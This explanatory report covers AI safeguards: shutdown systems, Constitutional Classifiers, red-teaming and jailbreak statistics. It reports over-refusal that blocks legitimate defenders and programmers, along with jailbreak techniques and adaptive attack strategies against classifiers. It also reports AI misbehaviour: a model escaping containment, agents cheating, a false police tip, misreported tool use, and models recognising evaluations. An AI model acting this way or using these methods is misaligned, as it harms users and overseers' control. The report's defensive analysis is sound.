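Stopping a model can be extremely fast once someone has decided to do it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's internal research jobs and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of the decision. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under test, and sends Control Room the identifier of any job that should stop.
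2. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
3. When the job next asks for computing time to produce more output, the software that runs the model checks its permission and refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions briefly before checking them again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to almost nothing. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request by default, so breaking Control Room doesn't let a model continue.

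The 35-second figure does not apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI says its public services have their own means of taking a model offline, but it has not given a comparable time for them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, treats research and public deployment as separate stages with different protections. Taking a public model offline is also a larger step, because it interrupts everyone's work rather than a single experiment.

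An incident in September 2026 shows why a halt has to work reliably. An internal OpenAI model escaped its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took five actions a minute. At that pace, an agent could take about 750 actions in two and a half hours.

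xAI probably had the technical means to restrict Grok from the start. It made Grok and owned X, so it did not need another company's cooperation. It had switched the bot off in July 2025 while staff looked for the instructions behind its praise of Hitler. It is unclear why the company didn't do the same in January. A more selective restriction may have taken some engineering, but the company could have disabled all image editing while it built one.

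X had reasons to delay restricting Grok, though not good ones. Conger and colleagues note that X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the platform's history on January 6, without mentioning the images. Grok had produced more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. A company that measures success by activity might welcome that increase. This doesn't prove that X delayed for commercial reasons, but the usual business measurements gave it no reason to stop.

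X also seems to have been poorly prepared. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The Act requires very large platforms to identify risks in advance, yet none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. If X had not considered what Grok might do, it probably had not decided when it would switch off part of it.

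Governments demanded action quickly but were slow to reach formal decisions. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened an investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia acted faster and blocked Grok outright. Ofcom's investigation did not reach the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law until October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The EU's investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people was taking effect. Formal penalties may make companies more careful next time, but they come too late to shorten an exposure window of days.

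### Why released weights cannot be recalled

These measures work only if the developer controls the computers that run the model, so they don't affect downloaded copies of open weights. The developer can delete its download page, but other people may already have posted copies elsewhere or built altered models from them. It can also forbid further use in a new license, but someone who wants to use the model for a crime will ignore the license.

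Releasing a corrected version helps only the people who install it. A business that wants a safer chatbot will probably do so, but an attacker who values the flaw has good reason to keep the old files, even after installing the new version. In the exposure formula, W therefore has no definite end, although the harm may decline as newer models replace the old one.

Developers and hosting companies can still make the faulty model harder to get. Many people don't have the hardware to run a very large model, so they rent access from a cloud service, which can switch the model off for its customers. Removing the main download page also stops some people who haven't downloaded the model yet. These steps are worth taking, but they work best against casual users, who are also the easiest to stop in other ways.

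A developer could keep some of the benefit of reactive correction by offering a model only through its own service for several months before releasing the weights. During that time, it could roll back or restrict the model if users found a serious fault. The trial would miss faults that appear only after someone retrains the model or removes its classifiers, which people can do with the weights but not through a hosted service.

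## Classifiers that block harmful requests as they arrive

Patches, rollbacks and withdrawals begin after someone has received a harmful output. A safeguard classifier that runs from the model's release can prevent the first one. The best-documented system of this kind, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, blocks most jailbreaks with modest drawbacks. But attackers can keep trying, and a stricter classifier also blocks more harmless requests.

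A developer could instead try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, but the Frontier Model Forum describes two problems with this. Research on dangerous germs helps people develop vaccines as well as weapons, so removing it would make the model much less useful to scientists. Users can also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. Developers therefore depend more on measures they apply after training, including classifiers.

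### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's original system has one classifier for requests and another for answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company builds them:

1. Staff write a "constitution," a list of rules in ordinary language about what users may and may not get. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.
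2. A language model with no training in refusing requests writes examples for every rule, with both harmful and harmless answers.
3. Language models translate and reword the examples, disguise some in the style of known jailbreaks, and write new attacks. Contractors supply ordinary harmless requests.
4. Anthropic trains the input classifier to judge requests and the output classifier to judge answers while the main model is still writing them.

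The rules on permitted content matter as much as the prohibitions, because a classifier trained without plenty of examples of harmless chemistry may learn to block chemistry in general.

After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer, but the user keeps any text already shown.

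Since a stopped answer can't resume, the highest score so far is what counts in use. But if Anthropic trained the classifier on that score alone, it would learn from only one token in each answer, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore switch gradually from each token's own score to the highest so far. If sₜ is the classifier's own score at token t, the score used in training is

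(1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Each classifier can catch some harmful content that the other misses. A disguised request may get past the input classifier but still produce an answer that the output classifier flags. The input classifier also blocks requests for answers in code, which the output classifier might not recognize as harmful.

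### Results and costs

An early version of the classifiers was very hard to break but unusable. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none of their 113 reports contained such answers to all ten. However, the classifiers refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

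One report seemed at first to have succeeded. The output classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a bug in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag. Testers therefore need to attack the whole product, not just the classifier.

For the improved version, Anthropic used smaller classifiers, wrote many more rules about permitted content and reset the thresholds. Staff chose the combination of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within fixed limits. On one public collection of longer conversations, for example, refusals could rise by no more than half a percentage point. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, along with the costs:

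| Measure | Claude alone | Claude with classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals in ordinary conversations | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

The rise in refusals was small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. But these classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, the false-positive rate was about 1.74 percent. The classifiers also use considerable computing power, because they run on every conversation even though very few have anything to do with weapons.

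### The February 2025 challenge

Unlike the computer-generated jailbreaks, people can change their attacks in response to the classifiers. In Anthropic's public contest of February 2025, participants tried to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another case was borderline because the participant had to feed the model parts of the last answer.

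Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, or less than two years of full-time work for one person. That is far more effort than a casual user would make, but not much for a well-funded group or for the combined users of a popular model.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in some respects. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers and retrain them after an attack. On the other hand, the main prizes were only $10,000 and $20,000, and Anthropic did not announce them until the third day.

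### The 2026 successor

In the original design, the output classifier judged an answer without seeing the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the system. Some scattered a harmful request among harmless material and had the model put it together. Others made the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that only someone who had seen the request could understand it.

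The new system judges the request and answer together. This made attacks harder but raised the cost of the classifiers by half, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cheaper first check. The final version works in two stages:

1. A probe checks every exchange. It is a simple calculation on the numbers that the main model already produces internally as it writes, so it costs almost nothing to run. In training, its scores are averages over 16 tokens, which keeps a single odd word from setting it off.
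2. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 55 percent for the probe and 45 percent for the classifier, to decide whether to block.

In a month-long trial on traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage. The system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic for refusal, or about 1 in 110 of the exchanges that reached the second stage. The probe can send exchanges on with weak evidence of harm because a false alarm at that stage uses some computing time but doesn't normally cause a refusal.

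The saving follows from a simple formula. If the first check costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share f of exchanges goes on to the second, the average cost is

C = c₁ + f × c₂.

An intermediate version used a small classifier for the first check. It took a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10 percent of traffic, for an average of about 0.43 × c₂. The probe takes almost no compute and passes on 5.5 percent of traffic, which lowers the average to about 0.055 × c₂, roughly an eighth as much.

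| System | Classifier cost (original design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, updated | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious flaw here if it gets useful answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1 percent to the computation needed to run the main model, compared with 23.7 percent in 2025.

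The final system clearly costs less to run, but its other improvements are less certain. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop in refusals compared with the 2025 system, which had a refusal rate of 0.38 percent. Compared with the updated version of the original design, the drop is only about a third. The final system also had the lowest rate of serious flaws, but testers found only one. If it were no more secure than the updated original, they would still find one flaw or none in that many attempts about 15 percent of the time.

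### Thresholds and the safety margin

Every classifier needs a threshold, and no threshold perfectly separates harmful from harmless requests. To illustrate the downside of a cautious threshold, suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Invented setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold: catches 90%, blocks 0.05% of harmless requests | 100 | about 5,000 |
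| Lower threshold: catches 99%, blocks 2% of harmless requests | 10 | about 200,000 |

The lower threshold stops 90 more harmful requests and blocks 195,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,200 for each extra harmful request stopped. That is far too many if the harmful requests are for rude jokes, but it might be acceptable if a missed request could help somebody spread a disease.

Anthropic blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless, and it calls these requests a safety margin. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Blocked requests still go to a less capable model, which by August was Opus 5 for biology.

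Passing blocked requests to a weaker model makes a wide margin easier to justify. If the weaker model served nine in ten of the blocked users equally well, the lower threshold in the example would leave about 20,000 more people a day with a worse answer, instead of 195,000. However, the classifier would then protect only against harmful help that the weaker model can't give.

The margin can also limit the effect of a jailbreak. A technique that makes requests look slightly safer may get a few borderline ones past the classifier, while clearly dangerous ones remain blocked. People may then disagree about whether the technique counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5's protections, and that Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards.

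For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defenses by breaking in, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
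| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing malware | Allow, though the margin catches some |

In *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, Bansal puts the rate of requests passed to the weaker model at less than 5 percent. This could be far higher than the 0.05 percent in the Sonnet 4.5 trial, though requests may have been counted differently. The Fable 5 classifiers also cover more subjects.

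### Defenders and programmers who get blocked

Security professionals object that these classifiers often block people who are trying to protect a system. A hired tester has permission and a criminal doesn't, but a classifier usually can't verify that from the conversation. Programmers similarly complain that the classifiers block debugging, even though Anthropic intends to allow it.

Honest users may also suffer more from a block than attackers do. A programmer who gets a refusal will probably give up or use another tool, but an attacker has a reason to search for a jailbreak or switch to a less protected model.

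OpenAI faces the same problem. According to OpenAI, the cyber safeguards on GPT‑5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and can inconvenience harmless users. Because "potentially harmful" activity includes work by defenders, the increase could mean that the safeguards stop many more attacks, interrupt many more defenders, or both.

Anthropic replies that a broad block allows an earlier release and can be narrowed later, as it was for biology. At launch the classifier blocked almost all biology requests, and the August update reduced the number passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent in tests. After the update, people could get help with lab results and ordinary coursework. The drop also shows how blunt the first version was, since Anthropic later decided to allow most of the requests it had blocked.

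The update did not help professional researchers much, because the classifier still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Developers offer professionals separate access based on who they are. Anthropic's verification program gives life scientists more permissive safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for approved defenders. One provides GPT‑5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and the other provides models trained specifically for cybersecurity.

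This is better than moving the threshold because it gives the developer information that the conversation lacks. It probably works best for employees of established organizations. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may find it harder to qualify, and a criminal who steals an approved account would face weaker safeguards.

### What happens when attackers try again

Gray Swan's per-attempt success rates for chemical weapons cover a model's safeguards as a whole, so they don't show how much of the protection comes from classifiers. If each attempt has the same chance q of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

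1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

| Model, November 2026 | Chance per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 50 | 164 |
| GPT‑6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 30 | 99 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 12 | 40 |

An attacker who makes one attempt a minute would still reach an even chance of success in 50 minutes at a success rate of 1.4 percent, compared with 12 minutes at 5.7 percent.

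Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who repeats a method that the classifier recognizes will keep failing, while one who finds a gap can use it again. Attackers also differ greatly in skill. In Gray Swan's public contest, a quarter of participants succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 successes each.

Suppose one attacker in ten succeeds on 14 percent of attempts and the others never succeed. The average is still 1.4 percent. After 50 attempts each, about 10 percent of attackers would have succeeded at least once, compared with 51 percent if all were equally skilled. But each skilled attacker would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding within five attempts. The average rate therefore overstates the danger from a typical attacker and understates the danger from a skilled one.

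Account bans limit the number of attempts. If a developer banned every account after ten attempts, an attacker with a 1.4 percent chance of success per attempt would have a 13 percent chance of succeeding before the ban. An attacker with a 5.7 percent chance per attempt would have a 44 percent chance. Either attacker could get the original 50 attempts back by using five accounts, so bans help much more if identity checks or payment make new accounts hard to get. Bans would do less against the skilled attackers in the example, who would each have a 78 percent chance of succeeding with their first account.

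Bans also depend on detecting attackers' attempts. An attacker whose early attempts all succeed never triggers a block, but the slower, more powerful classifiers that Anthropic runs offline can still reveal them.

A low success rate is more reassuring when an attacker needs many answers. If 1.4 percent of attempts succeed, an attacker who needs ten separate successes would have to make about 700 attempts on average. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT‑5.6 rely on this idea by placing barriers at several steps on the way to severe harm. A universal jailbreak undermines this calculation, because most of the work goes into finding it and later answers take little effort.

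### Attackers who study the defense

Constitutional Classifiers++ did well against bounty hunters, but specialists outside that program broke an intermediate version that used a small classifier as its first stage. Cunningham and colleagues report that the specialists found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system was harder to break in the bounty tests, but those tests don't show how it would fare against the same specialists.

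Some attacks that get past classifiers also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on difficult science questions, where Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 percent correctly. One attack lowered its score to 49 percent and the other to 32 percent. An attacker who relied on such answers would get many wrong instructions. But the difference between the two scores suggests that somebody could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

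Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security company's account of OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before OpenAI launched GPT‑5.6. The testers developed some within hours. The jailbreaks worked through long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

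OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* later reported no universal jailbreak on GPT‑5.6 Sol, but FAR.AI had combined known techniques, whereas the institute's experts had developed attacks specifically for this model. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and planned to continue after release.

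### Harms that a classifier can recognize

Classifiers work best when staff can write down what is forbidden and the evidence is in the conversation. Requests for help making a chemical weapon meet both conditions fairly well. Very few people have a legitimate reason to ask for such help, so a classifier that errs toward blocking inconveniences few users. Biology and cybersecurity are harder because many people need similar information for their jobs.

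Training alone may not stop a model from giving harmful answers, even on these subjects. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that without the additional safeguards, the model occasionally included hazardous details, such as an analysis of how different mutations might affect a virus's potential to cause a pandemic. A classifier can detect such a passage without information about the user's intentions.

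Sycophancy is much harder to define in this way. "Your plan is excellent" may be a fair answer, but it is harmful if the plan is about to lose the user their savings, so the classifier would have to judge the plan itself, perhaps with facts that the user left out. The harm may also come from months of mild encouragement in which no single answer looks bad enough to block. Even when a classifier detects flattery, stopping the conversation doesn't give the user the honest advice they needed.

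Agents' harmful actions can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. A classifier can recognize an attempt to escape from a test environment, because the developer can list the systems that the agent may use. But the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police went through an ordinary form on a public website. The same message would have been acceptable from a real witness, so a rule against it would have had to depend on who was sending it and why. Banning agents from submitting forms would have prevented the tip, but it would also stop them from booking appointments.

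Artificial Analysis drew a similar boundary when it published its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. The index combines five sets of tests, in which models earn points for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type. Refusals count for more, but a model that refused everything could not get the top score. The first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including weapons, offensive hacking and child abuse. Artificial Analysis left out manipulation and bias because the right response is a matter of judgment, and postponed sycophancy to a later version.

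Controlled tests can still measure these failures. Gray Swan gives agents 25 scenarios in which they might cheat to complete an ordinary task. GPT‑6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon in 8 percent. The people who wrote the scenarios knew what an honest solution would look like, but a classifier monitoring an agent at work for a customer often has no such solution for comparison.

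## Red teaming before release

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model fail. A developer that finds a jailbreak this way can fix it before releasing the model. Red teaming is much better at finding jailbreaks than at proving that none remain, and it reveals little about failures that occur once in millions of ordinary conversations.

### How a round of testing works

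OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety account that the company published in July, describes a fairly complete example:

1. Staff choose the threats. For cyberattacks, OpenAI concentrated on intrusions into industrial control systems, attacks that spread by themselves through widely used software, and multibillion-dollar break-ins at banks. Serious help with these takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so OpenAI worried more about universal jailbreaks than about single bad answers.
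2. The developer gives testers access to the model and its safeguards.
3. Human experts and automated systems attack them.
4. Staff reproduce the successful attacks and change the model, its classifiers or its policies.
5. Testers repeat the old attacks and look for new ones.
6. The company decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

Four private testing organizations had access to GPT‑5.6 for more than a month, starting on June 3. Unlike real attackers, they could see the classifiers' verdicts immediately and read the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides whether to block an answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also received the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, which real attackers don't have either.

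According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT‑5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI also gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a version that refused fewer requests, which let them measure the model's hacking ability without first breaking its safeguards.

The UK institute's access depends on the companies' cooperation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld a new model from the institute before release in September 2026. A year earlier, the company had said it gave government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development. The institute can still test a model after launch, but by then the public is already using it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier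 AI Auditing*, point out that developers can influence what outside assessments cover and what the assessors publish.

The developer makes the final decision about release, and the test results are rarely free of failures. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, GPT‑5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient because an attacker would also have to get past the model's own refusals and avoid an account ban. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how often one attack defeats several layers at once.

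### Flaws repaired before launch

OpenAI documented one of the GPT‑5.6 repairs from discovery to retest. Its automated search found a universal jailbreak that barely reduced the model's abilities. On CyberGym, a collection of software-security tasks, GPT‑5.6 Sol solved 83.6 percent normally and 83.0 percent with the jailbreak when no safeguards blocked it. With the safeguards running, the attack at first succeeded on 10 percent of the tasks. After OpenAI added protections and ran the attack again, the success rate fell to 0 percent.

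That result covers only one attack. OpenAI also worked to block the jailbreaks the UK institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT‑5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check the final safeguards because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that other outside testers had found and confirmed. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the launch version blocked the institute's jailbreak.

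Repairs can be very quick when the report is good. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes two new flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. An attack using them worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It is unclear whether the fix came before the product's launch, so the case is better evidence of fast repair than of prevention.

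Government testers have also designed attacks tailored to Anthropic's defenses. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published by Anthropic, describes universal jailbreaks that split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. Finding these jailbreaks helped the company improve its filters. Thousands of hours of testing before Fable 5's launch turned up no universal jailbreak, but still missed the narrow technique that Amazon's researchers soon found.

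### How long experts take to break a model

Testers nearly always succeed eventually, so the time they need is more informative than whether they succeed. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the UK AI Security Institute, compared models this way in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (December 1, 2025), though he calls the measure rough. The main comparison is in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published later that month.

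| Model | Type of request | Expert time needed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024 or 2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | December 2025 |
| Another, released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours | December 2025 |
| GPT‑5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | April 2026 |
| GPT‑5.6 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours | July 2026 |

The first two rows show a roughly 40-fold increase. The testers used an already public attack on the earlier model but had to invent a new one for the later model. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the progress to extra training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

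The improvement was also uneven. Davies described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time for the same type of request ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Reporting a single time for a model can therefore be very misleading.

In the later tests, experts with good access could still break leading models in less than a working day. A novice would probably need far longer, but once one person finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it. The results do not show whether safeguards have become stronger or weaker since 2025, because the later tests covered cyberattacks instead of biology and the GPT‑5.6 testers had unusually detailed information about the defenses.

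More capable models do not reliably resist attacks better. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance in a public attack contest. GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies sees a slight positive trend but thinks companies' investment in safeguards matters much more. If so, developers can't rely on greater capability alone to prevent jailbreaks in their next models.

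### What a clean random test can rule out

For failures that nobody is trying to cause, such as bad medical advice, testers can sample ordinary conversations and count the faulty answers. If each conversation has the same chance p of failure, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5 percent of the time satisfies

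(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which for large n gives

p ≈ 3 / n.

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a model will handle 100 million conversations a day:

| Random tests with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

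The true number of failures may be much lower, even zero, but 100,000 tests without a failure aren't enough to distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 3,000 times a day. Ruling out more than one failure a day would take as many tests as the public has conversations with the model in three days.

If the graders miss a quarter of the failures, as FAR.AI's automated graders roughly did with jailbreaks, the bound rises to 4/n, and even after 100,000 clean tests there could be up to 4,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble what users will actually ask. A million prompts written by staff may reveal little about how the model answers a question that only worried parents ask.

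### Why directed attacks find rare jailbreaks

An attacker can find a failure that random testing would almost never encounter, because the attacker learns from each attempt. Suppose a jailbreak requires eight separate choices, such as a style or a setting, with ten options for each, and only one of the 100 million combinations works. Random guessing would take 100 million attempts on average. An attacker who could see after each attempt whether a particular choice was right would need at most 80.

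Real safeguards don't give such clear signals, which is why the classifier verdicts that OpenAI showed its testers are so useful. Testers can change one part of a prompt, see whether the classifier rates it as less suspicious, and keep the change if it does. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute built an automated system that works this way. According to Anthropic, the system turned a weaker attack into an effective universal jailbreak. In February 2026, the UK institute announced another automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

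In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026), Franco tested Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 using four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco reports that fixed disguises almost never worked and that attacks which adapted step by step caused most of the remaining failures. A developer that tested only a list of old jailbreaks would therefore greatly overestimate how well its model resists attack.

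Old jailbreaks are still useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened a gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such regression tests together with harder ones. OpenAI used an attacking model that had supplied no training data for half the prompts in its fixed tests, to see whether the protection extended to unfamiliar attacks. In another test, an attacker adapts over several messages and gets a set number of attempts. The model passes only if it resists every attempt, which is closer to what a developer faces, since real attackers need only one success.

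The 3/n rule doesn't apply when a directed search finds nothing, because the attempts weren't random or independent. The result shows only that testers with a certain skill, access and amount of time did not succeed. It is still better evidence that the model resists jailbreaks than the same number of random conversations would be.

### Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

Developers can make random testing more realistic by using conversations that people have already had. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company removes the old model's last answer from past conversations and has the new model write its own. Automated graders then check the new answers for misbehavior. OpenAI uses the rate in this sample to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and can later compare the forecast with what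 happens.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in a study of GPT‑5.4, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time for types of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half. Tests made from deliberately difficult prompts were right 54 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. Difficult prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but they are evidently a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter those weaknesses.

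The predicted rates are less exact. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5 and worst errors of around a factor of ten. Before GPT‑5.6's release, OpenAI predicted that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would break its harassment rules. At 100 million answers a day, that would be 8,600 violations a day. A typical error would put the true number at about 5,700 or 12,900, which is close enough for planning. A tenfold error could mean 86,000.

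Simulation can also uncover behavior that nobody thought to test for. GPT‑5.1 repeatedly used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Automated review of simulated conversations would have caught this behavior before release.

Simulation makes the sample more realistic, but the 3/n bound still applies, so finding a failure that happens once in ten million answers still takes millions of simulated answers. Predicting such a rate from a small sample requires an assumption about how failures are distributed, which may be wrong even if it is plausible.

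*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) illustrates the problem. Topol sent each of 60 harmful prompts to three small models up to ten times and recorded when each model first complied. After five attempts, Microsoft's Phi‑3 Mini had not complied with 57 percent of the prompts. If every prompt had the same chance of succeeding on each attempt, that share would have fallen to about 32 percent after ten. It fell only to 48 percent, because most of the prompts that worked did so within the first five attempts.

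In this case the simple forecast was too pessimistic. It could also be too optimistic if testers sampled only easy prompts and missed a small group of prompts that nearly always succeed. Topol's method is useful because its calculation includes the prompts that never succeeded, but the experiment is too small to support forecasts for leading models. An automated judge graded the answers, and in a separate check it disagreed with human labels in 17 percent of cases.

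### What testing misses

Testers can miss a failure by testing a model in the wrong situations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results from a test that tempted models to break into surrounding computer systems instead of solving a difficult task. GPT‑5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards, while GPT‑6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, never did. On September 28, 25 days after Astra's system card came out, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack reaches a target through software or services it depends on.

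Both results can be right, because a model may misbehave under one incentive but not under another. OpenAI had already added a note to the system card on September 9 that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that 16 percent of samples from GPT‑5.6 Sol mentioned being evaluated, compared with 43 percent for an early version of GPT‑5.5. The newer model may recognize tests less often, or it may only mention them less. Replaying real conversations helps because they contain few signs of a test, but it can't cover uses that don't exist yet.

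A product can change after it is tested. In the Grok episode, adding an edit button made an existing weakness far more harmful. On September 29, OpenAI updated Astra's system card with an appendix about "dots," always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works continuously can make mistakes that could not occur in a short conversation. Brundage and colleagues warn that an outside assessment can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend continuous automated checks and new reviews after major changes.

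Agents that interact create still more situations to test. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and some failures require a larger group, such as the group that coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. Testing each agent alone would not reveal a failure that starts with a message from another agent. But testing agents together can also be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

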